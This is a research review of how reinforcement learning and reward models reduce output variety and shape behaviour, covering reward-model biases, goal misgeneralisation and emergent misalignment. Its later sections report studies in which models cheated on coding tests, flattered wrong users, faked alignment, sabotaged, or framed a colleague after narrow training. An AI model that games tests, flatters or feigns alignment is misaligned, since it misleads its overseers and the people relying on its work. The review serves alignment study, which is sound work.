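GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), comes directly from the ratio formula. The developer sets a reward threshold above which an answer counts as good. In each training batch, the algorithm uses the good answer that is most likely under the starting model as an anchor. Every good answer then gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of τ log(π₀(anchor)/π₀(answer)). The bonus exactly cancels the answer's lower starting probability, so the new best policy gives all good answers equally often. For the 9-to-1 pair at τ = 0.001, the less likely answer's bonus is only 0.0022.

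To test this, the team asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With the ordinary reward, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers in all but one of the runs, which covered several values of τ and several seeds. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to produce both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward.

MARA changes only the reward, keeping the KL penalty and the training algorithm the same. Its success supports the claim that the collapse follows from the objective, because the formula predicted which change in reward would restore variety. However, the ordinary runs don't fit the formula perfectly. Most of the runs that collapsed settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The best policy could never favour 2, so any run that settled on 2 had missed the optimum, and the objective can't be the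 whole explanation.

The team also trained a small chat model with a reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts at a prompt. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after ordinary training and 4.62 with the better version of MARA. Average reward, on the original scale, was 10.94 before training, 15.56 after ordinary training and 15.33 with MARA. The lower variety is therefore incidental to the goal of high average reward on this task, because a developer who can tolerate a loss of 0.25 points can avoid it.

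### Collapse that comes from the updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the problem comes from maximising average reward, even without a KL penalty. They analyse gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Each outcome gets a push equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Of two equally good outcomes, the more likely one gets the bigger push, which makes it even more likely and its next push bigger again.

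The paper's title attributes the collapse to the objective, but its argument is about how gradient ascent moves. A policy that splits evenly between two equally rewarded outcomes earns exactly as much as one that collapses onto one of them, so maximizing average reward doesn't require collapse. The feedback also requires some outcomes to earn less, because if every outcome earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change.

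The experiment by Sinha and colleagues fits this reading. They built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, where 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. A policy that chose evenly among the paths would reach the first destination 83% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO reached both destinations early in training but ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness.

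Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs in the batch. This kept the two destinations roughly balanced. On puzzles about reconstructing 3D structures from a top view, it raised the share of valid solutions the trained model found from 32% to 90%. If we average the rescaled reward over a policy's own outcomes, the frequencies cancel, and the total is the same for every policy that sometimes produces each outcome. The remedy must therefore work by changing the updates, not by giving varied policies a higher score. This is good evidence that the updates caused the collapse.

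### Raters who prefer typical text

A rival explanation is that bias in the preference data reduces variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a finding from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) that annotators tended to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. This typicality bias would reduce variety even if the reward model captured the annotators' preferences perfectly.

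The best-policy formula shows how strong the effect could be. If the raters' taste adds α log π₀(y) to the reward of each answer, the best policy raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/τ before applying the rest of the reward. A starting preference of 9 to 1 between two equally good answers then becomes 81 to 1 if α equals τ, and 729 to 1 if α is twice τ.

The two explanations are compatible but predict different things. With typicality bias, training sharpens the starting model's preferences among equally good answers, whereas the KL penalty alone preserves them. Typicality bias can't explain the collapse in the 1-or-2 task, because a program assigned the rewards. For jokes and stories rated by people, both effects could easily be present. If so, the objective of winning these raters' approval entails some loss of variety that the developer's written target does not.

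Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If this works, the model can still produce varied answers, but ordinary prompts don't bring them out.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning doesn't entail a loss of diversity. The policy that minimises its loss copies the distribution of the training answers, including their variety. They measure repetition by the probability that two independent answers to a prompt coincide, and show that this probability differs between the model and the data by at most the square root of the KL divergence between data and model. If a model is within 0.01 of the best possible loss, its repetition can therefore differ from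 that of the data by at most 10 percentage points. When they fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to social surveys, all four came close to the human level of repetition, including three that had started at 1.6 to 2.9 times that level.

A faithful copy of repetitive data will be repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues also cite research that found diversity dropped most during supervised fine-tuning for some model families and during DPO for others.

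### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". To change that, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.75 or 0.9.

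The proof that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing applies only to policies that don't know the answer. If training could give any answer any probability, as the KL formula assumes, the best policy would state the right birthday and never have to guess or abstain. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't entail sounding sure, because a grader that checks only the date gives "probably 3 March" the same mark as "3 March". If models guess in a confident tone, the cause may be raters who like confidence, or a grader that marks hedged answers as wrong.

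### Trained models are not optimal policies

All of these proofs describe optimal or near-optimal policies, and a trained model's policy may be neither. Shapira and colleagues call their version idealised, and say that standard algorithms are designed to approximate it when the model is flexible enough and training runs nearly to completion. Dymetman distinguishes between a model that cannot represent the best policy and one that can, but whose training fails to find it.

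He illustrates both with a tiny model that writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't reliably match the last token to the first unless it repeats itself. At τ = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At τ = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. If the starting model were restricted to correct sequences, with their relative probabilities unchanged, it would put about 49% on the six that training all but eliminated. When Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the best policy, training still collapsed at small τ. Starting training from a solution for a moderate τ made the collapse much milder.

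Real training can therefore remove more variety than the objective requires. Training that stops early can instead leave a behaviour rarer than the formula predicts.

Alex Turner makes a more general objection in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the model led to the rewarded action, so the trained model won't necessarily pursue reward or do whatever would earn the most. In particular, training can't reinforce an action that the model never tries.

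One reply is that none of these proofs shows what the model wants. Shapira and colleagues' covariance describes which answers gain probability, and it would hold even if the model were just a table of numbers. The direction of the change also doesn't depend on reaching the optimum. Under weak pressure, the behaviour rate changes by roughly the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, divided by τ, so the shift begins well before training is complete. In their experiments, whether the reward favoured the behaviour predicted which way the models drifted.

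Turner's point about untried actions is harder to answer. Consider a trick with a starting probability of one in a trillion that earns 1 point more than any other answer. At τ = 0.001 the formula multiplies its odds by e^1000, so the best policy uses the trick practically every time. But a training run that samples a few million answers will almost certainly never find it. Starting models usually show flattery, padding, refusals and political slant, however, often enough for training to find and reinforce them.

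## Testing and varying the reward model

To use the best-policy formula, we need to know the reward of every answer. That is easy when a simple program assigns the rewards. But a reward model is a neural network with up to tens of billions of parameters, and nobody can look up how much it adds for flattery, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They can edit an answer and see whether its score changes, or train the reward model again with a different training setup and see whether it still rewards the same things.

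### Editing one feature of an answer

A fair test of whether a reward model favours or penalises a feature needs two versions of each answer that differ only in that feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of answers with and without the feature can mislead. If the negative film reviews in a dataset happen to contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise negativity.

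A language model can write the second version of a text, but it rarely changes only the intended feature. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. To show how this distorts the results, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the first letter affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant. An opening vowel therefore seems to lower the score by two points, although the gain came from the corrected spelling.

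Their solution is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o turns the consonant version back into one that begins with a vowel. The new version has no typos either, and it also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect, zero:

effect of a feature = average of (score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it)

As the team increased the share of misspelt words, the estimates from plain averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

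The method is sure to work if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the feature. Correcting typos meets the first condition, because GPT-4o does it in both directions. Length is harder to handle, because the rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and take something out to shorten it.

Reber and colleagues tested leading public reward models and found that length affected reward much less than plain averages suggested. They think "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. One of the models was meant to correct another's biases, including length bias. They estimate that it improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

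In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made an edit that doesn't need a rewriter. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When the correct answer had this hedge, the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. The hedge must have caused these differences, because nothing else in the text had changed. Training on such scores would teach a model to sound sure when it is guessing.

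The same team tested length on school maths problems. An older reward model picked correct answers over wrong ones no more often than chance, until the researchers padded the correct answers from about 170 words to about 480. Several newer reward models did worse with the padded correct answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A reward model trained on preference data evidently need not reward length.

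These tests cover only features that somebody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to generate candidate features automatically by explaining a reward model's choices and keeping the explanations that seem unrelated to quality.

### Comparing the scores with people's judgements

An edit can show that a feature raises the score, but not whether it should. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore also showed the edited answers to people. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used double rewriting to produce two answers to each question, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves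 because it required expert knowledge.

They then scored the pairs with four reward models, built on Gemma or Llama models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. The language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose between the answers directly.

The paper measures skew, the share of pairs in which a scorer favours the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the scorer disagrees with the majority of people. The ideal skew matches people's skew, which may be far from 50%. Skew measures how often the answer with more of the feature scores higher. It doesn't measure how much higher, which matters a great deal in training.

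| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | somewhat below people's | about 50% |

On average, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at 12.6% for the reward models, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human labels, since the three judges' agreement with each other ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness.

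In the sycophancy test, the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but they did little better than chance at picking the pairs in which people favoured them. They disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had picked the flattering answer at random half the time. The three language models acting as judges favoured the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, far more often than people did.

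Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between the two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Across the five features, the correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. The reward models therefore tended to give higher scores to answers with more of these features, though people mildly disliked the features on the whole.

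Comparing the reward model's preferences with those of raters helps locate the source of a behaviour. If raters share the reward model's preference for a feature, the model probably learned it from them through the preference data. A more accurate reward model would reward the feature just as much, so the behaviour may well follow from the goal of pleasing raters. If raters don't share the preference, the error comes from the reward model itself. A policy may still need the behaviour to score well on that reward model, but wouldn't need it to please raters.

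By this reasoning, the reward for lists comes from the data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was structured. The reward models turned that moderate preference into a strong one, but people shown the edited pairs preferred structure just as strongly.

The evidence on jargon is less clear. When only one answer contained jargon, the original annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, so they were close to indifferent, as were the reward models at 47.5%. Only the people who judged the edited pairs had a strong preference. They had not labelled the training data, and the two groups may have different tastes. Alternatively, jargon in the training data may have come with real expertise, which made up for the jargon. Distinguishing these explanations would require showing the edited pairs to the original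 annotators.

The edits also sometimes change more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of lengthening, the short answer is a sentence about the benefits of exercise for the heart, muscles and stress. The long version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds advice and jargon as well as words. In an example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of short points with headings, while the specific answer is ordinary prose. The same reward models nearly always favour structure, so headings could account for part of their apparent preference for vagueness. A second rewrite can't cancel this side effect, because only the vague version has headings.

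### Retraining on edited answers

If a preference for some feature is the reward model's own error, a developer should be able to remove it without making the model worse at scoring answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this by taking preference pairs in which neither answer had the feature and adding it to only the rejected one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature.

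Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed, so the old preferences were mostly unnecessary for doing well on it.

The results varied widely by feature. Miscalibration fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The last three changes could be due to chance, since there were only 100 pairs per feature and the 95% confidence intervals include zero. If real, the increases would make sense, because the answer with the added feature loses in every new pair. Training can therefore only lower the reward for that feature, and the reward models had not been overrating structure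 or sycophancy to begin with.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced length skew from 60.1% to 45.2%, jargon skew from 47.5% to about 23%, and vagueness skew from about 61% to 38.5%. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Changing the model underneath

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of text. The original language model is therefore a possible source of bias, in addition to the preference data.

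*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading public reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. The models scored words from a psychological dictionary as answers to 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word. The dictionary lists words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and for communion, such as "love" and "family". The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

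The difference had a medium effect size, but it appeared at the top of the rankings, where it matters most for training. When the team scored the whole shared vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for the Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

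Public reward models also differ in their data and training methods, so the team looked for the same pattern in the language models that reward models are built on. They found it in the probabilities that the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to the words. The pretrained versions showed it too, so reward training can't have created it.

They also used the best-policy formula in reverse. If π₁ and π₂ are any two models, then the reward

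r(y) = τ log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + constant

would turn the first into the second. Very improbable tokens can get extreme values, so the team weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the reward that would turn the chat version of Gemma 2 2B into that of Llama 3.2 3B is highest for "Freedom". "Love" has the lowest reward apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

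Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from these two small chat models, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On a different dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and around 100,000 pairs removed most of it.

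More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models. One built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and still differed from the others after training on 100,000 pairs. A clear gap also remained between public Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its values too.

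These results make sense if the preference pairs contain little information about whether love is better than freedom, so that pretraining determines how the model ranks them. The objective of predicting the preferences does not require a model to favour either one, because models that favour love and models that favour freedom can both predict the preferences well. Repeating the training on the same underlying model would not reveal that the objective allows both.

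If the reward model and the policy come from the same pretrained model, that model's tendencies can enter the training objective in two ways. The KL penalty discourages the policy from departing from them, and the reward model may also give higher scores to outputs that show them. The second effect would resemble typicality bias in raters, but it would not require any such bias in the data. Nobody in this study trained a policy, so this remains a prediction.

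### Changing only the seed

Two reward models can disagree even if they have the same architecture and were trained on the same data. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues took five T5 models that differed only in pretraining seed and fine-tuned each with five further seeds, producing 25 reward models that were about equally accurate. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, so a developer who varies only the fine-tuning seed will underestimate how much a reward model's choices depend on chance.

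This suggests using an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the developer takes the average or median score. If only one model has a quirk, the others will dilute its effect. In a summarisation task with best-of-N sampling, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that differed in fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with five that differed in pretraining seed. Ensembles could not remove errors that all five models shared, such as the preference for long summaries.

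Later studies have found similar instability in newer models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data. The models shared a frozen copy of Gemma 2B, and only their final scoring layers were trained separately, yet their scores for identical answers still varied substantially. Part of that variation may be harmless, because preference training fixes only the difference between two answers' scores. One reward model can score every answer to a prompt three points higher than another and still rank them the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues changed their training objective to prevent such shifts.

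*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that, across five seeds, the spread was only about 0.011 in overall benchmark score but 0.072 on a part of the benchmark that tests subtle preferences. A developer who looks only at the overall score could miss a behaviour that depends on the seed.

### Changing the weight of each preference pair

Researchers can also vary the preference data by reweighting it, without adding or editing answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) estimated how giving more weight to each Skywork pair would change a reward model's errors on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from correctness. On its easy questions, the correct answer is longer or more richly formatted than the wrong one, and on its hard questions, the correct answer is plainer. They then retrained the model with weights that should make it worse on the easy questions and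 better on the hard ones.

With ordinary weights, a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B was right on 87.6% of the easy questions and 42.4% of the hard ones. With the new weights, but the same pairs and underlying model, it was right on 73.6% and 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. The gap shrank from about 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy barely changed.

The weights also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 without being recalculated, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. Weights that depended on a quirk of one network would be unlikely to transfer like this, so much of the style bias probably comes from the data. The transfer to Llama was only partial, so the underlying model may also matter. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the data and the learning process together.

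### From a biased score to a biased model

None of these tests shows by itself what a trained policy will do. An edit measures the effect of one feature with everything else held fixed, but training rewards whole answers, in which features occur together.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for correct working and subtracts 0.1 if the answer is long. Half of the starting model's answers are long with correct working, 1% are short with correct working, and 49% are short without it. Their rewards are 0.4, 0.5 and 0, respectively. An edit test would correctly show that length lowers the score. But at τ = 0.1, the best policy gives long answers 93% of the time, because nearly all of the starting model's answers with correct working are long. At τ = 0.02, most answers are short with correct working, and only 25% are long. The plain averages that RATE avoids can therefore help predict the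 effect of training, provided that the answers come from the model about to be trained.

A reward model's bias may also be weaker in the trained policy. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference for odd signatures, such as strings of emojis, in 1% of the training examples, where the answers were about documents containing a rare marker. The trained policies learned the preference only weakly, and a statistical test detected it in 67% of them on one dataset, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens reward-model biases instead of amplifying them. That may be true of biases that apply to one prompt in a hundred, but a preference for lists can affect almost any prompt, and training greatly amplified it in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

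The most direct check is to change the reward model and train the policy again. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only a reward model's last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. They estimated which direction in that representation goes with a feature such as length, and reduced the layer's weight along it. This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Mistral 7B from 20.3% to 56.1% on a test set where style conflicts with people's preferences.

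They then trained two small chat models with the original scores and with the edited ones. Training with the edited scores led to less verbosity and sycophancy, with answers of comparable quality. This is good evidence that the reward model had been causing some of both, and that the chat models could write answers of that quality without them. However, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality, verbosity and sycophancy, and a language model's ratings may differ from people's.

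## Retraining with one ingredient changed

*BiasReducer* edits a reward model and trains again, which shows what the reward contributes to a behaviour. To learn whether the reward requires the behaviour, researchers instead keep the reward and change one other thing about the training run, such as the prompt, the algorithm, the starting model or the seed. If the new model earns about as much reward without the behaviour, the reward does not require it.

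### Agents that ran past the coin

The older example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the far right. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

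On the training levels, running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour either. Yet agents trained with different random seeds consistently learned to run right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training produces whichever goal is easier to learn.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Both changes alter the objective slightly, since running right no longer guarantees the reward. But an agent that goes for the coin should also do well on the original levels, so it is a counterexample to the claim that running right follows from the original objective.

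*CoinRun* (2023) kept the original training levels and changed the algorithm. The new agent also practised on levels where the coin was in a different place, without receiving reward information there, and learned to go back for it.

### Cheating on tests and misbehaving elsewhere

Language models can also learn more than their training examples show. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts the original case, in which models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

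Reward hacking can have the same effect, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) describes this misbehaviour as strong and consistent across all the Anthropic team's evaluations, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors and pretending to be aligned.

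In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a smaller version on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions failed. By the end of training, the models cheated on nearly every problem. They also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where a trading assistant can frame a colleague to gain influence. Models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed did not become worse in these scenarios, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

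Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with one addition to the prompt, a statement that cheating was acceptable in this case. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Each condition had five runs. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen the same effect, and that inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

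Both conditions rewarded models for passing the tests, and both sets of models passed by cheating. A model can therefore earn this reward without the wider misconduct, but it has to cheat to pass a test that is wrong, so only the cheating follows from the reward.

This argument is incomplete because the prompts are part of the objective, and the added statement changes them. An inoculated model that cheats only with permission would earn little reward on the original prompts, so it would not be a counterexample for the original objective. To rule this out, a researcher has to remove the permission and check that the model still earns the reward.

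Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment avoids the problem because they never gave the models permission to cheat. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. Yet the training caused almost no misconduct on the standard tests, including the six from the Anthropic study. Partway through training, the researchers began telling the model that cheating would be evil, hoping that disobeying would lead it to misbehave in other ways. The reward dipped and then recovered, but the model still didn't misbehave more broadly. Nobody knows the highest reward these tasks allow, but the models reached a high rate of cheating with almost no broader misconduct.

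Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found less consistent results in Olmo and GPT-OSS models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct varied a lot between models and tests. Giving permission to cheat had no clear benefit, and the highest rates of misconduct on two tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. That experiment had one run per prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, and most of the misconduct rates were low, so it is fairly weak evidence against inoculation. It also doesn't invalidate the counterexamples from other models.

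### Inoculation against other traits

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered later questions in English but still often used capitals. The team suggests that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

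They then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each training prompt. Broad misconduct fell sharply in all three cases. The narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, remained even without the instruction. This experiment provides the check that was missing from the argument about cheating, although here the models learned by copying examples rather than by earning a reward.

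Any change to the prompt might have had this effect, so the team also tested a placebo. It closely resembled an instruction about faulty code that had worked, but it didn't mention the faults, and it gave no protection.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested four other settings and mostly averaged results over at least five seeds. In one setting, they trained a small Gemma model on maths problems where the user proposes a solution and the assistant praises it. The user was always right in the training data, so, as with the coin, the data didn't distinguish between agreeing with correct users and agreeing with everyone. The model learned to agree even with users who were wrong. Telling it during training that the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the original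 task. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

In another setting, every training answer was code that passed the visible test and failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. On ordinary prompts, the objective of copying those answers entails cheating, because a model that wrote correct code would do badly on it. Inoculation helped by changing that objective, so the result doesn't show that the cheating was incidental.

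### Misconduct that needs a cue

A model can also seem cured because the tests don't resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when a system prompt told the model to answer the same questions in a code template. With that prompt, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

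Similarly, inoculated models misbehaved when they saw the inoculation prompt again, and sometimes when they saw a harmless prompt of similar form or even one with the opposite meaning. They misbehaved less, but did not stop, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. These models learned by imitation, so the results may differ for reinforcement learning. Still, a low misconduct rate on everyday questions doesn't show whether misconduct on prompts that look like the training tasks follows from the objective.

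### Why training tends to find the broad solution

It is odd that models so often learn a broad habit if a narrow one is enough to do well. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post reviewing this research, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that the broadly misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss than the narrow one. Loss is the error that fine-tuning reduces, so the broad model is slightly better at what it was trained to do.

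With a small enough tolerance, this would count as entailment, because no narrow model would match the best score. But if the difference in loss between the narrow and broad models is smaller than the variation between seeds, the objective barely distinguishes them, although training might still find the broad one nearly every time.

Soligo and colleagues kept misconduct narrow by adding a KL penalty during fine-tuning, as cited in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites a comparison of several such methods, none of which prevented all broad misconduct while preserving the narrow habit.

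The fine-tuning loss depends only on how a model responds to the training prompts, so a policy that wrote the same insecure code as the broad model but behaved perfectly everywhere else would have the same loss. The objective can therefore entail broad misconduct only within a smaller class of policies, such as those that a particular network and training method can produce. For most of these experiments, it is more accurate to call the misconduct likely under this training method than entailed by the objective.

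*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most of its experiments, misconduct increased as the loss on the training data fell, and changing the learning schedule did not lead to a meaningfully different solution. We would expect both results if the objective required misconduct. But longer training lowers the loss and also gives the misconduct more time to spread, and the schedule is only one of many things that could be varied.

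The starting model seems to matter more. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts were from the training data in the starting model's internal representations. In all twelve settings, misconduct was rarer on more distant prompts, so researchers can partly predict its spread before training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Of the eleven models in its results, two became broadly misaligned under both seeds, three gave inconsistent results, and six showed no clear effect. Some of the six may have learned the insecure code less well. If they learned it equally well, a model can learn to copy insecure code without broad misconduct.

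### Why a control run is needed

Comparing a model before and after training shows that the training changed it, but not which part of the training was responsible. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that this comparison can be misleading. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow written rules that included avoiding harm, never gaming an evaluation, preferring six particular cheeses and favouring America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking a rule, either by answering disguised harmful requests or by cheating on coding tasks.

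The preference for America often weakened afterwards, but it also weakened in models that weren't rewarded for bad behaviour. The team trained two of the models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had made exploitable. These models had almost always picked the American company before this training, but afterwards they picked it 59.5% and 77% of the time. In another control, which replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones, the preference for the cheeses stayed at 90% or more, while the preference for America ended anywhere from 19% to 89%. Reinforcement learning can evidently erode a preference that the reward neither favours nor opposes, so the weakening doesn't show that rewarding bad behaviour damaged the model's character in general.

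The same controls help explain an increase in lying. The table shows how often two models lied on an honesty test. The models had the same rules but different reasons for following them.

| Reason given for the rules | Before | After ordinary coding tasks | After exploitable coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rulebook assigns them | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| They serve American interests | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

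The middle column shows that ordinary tasks produced 6.6 points of the first model's 10.8-point increase. Without it, a reader would attribute the whole increase to the exploitable tasks. For the second model, training on ordinary tasks led to more lying than training on exploitable ones.

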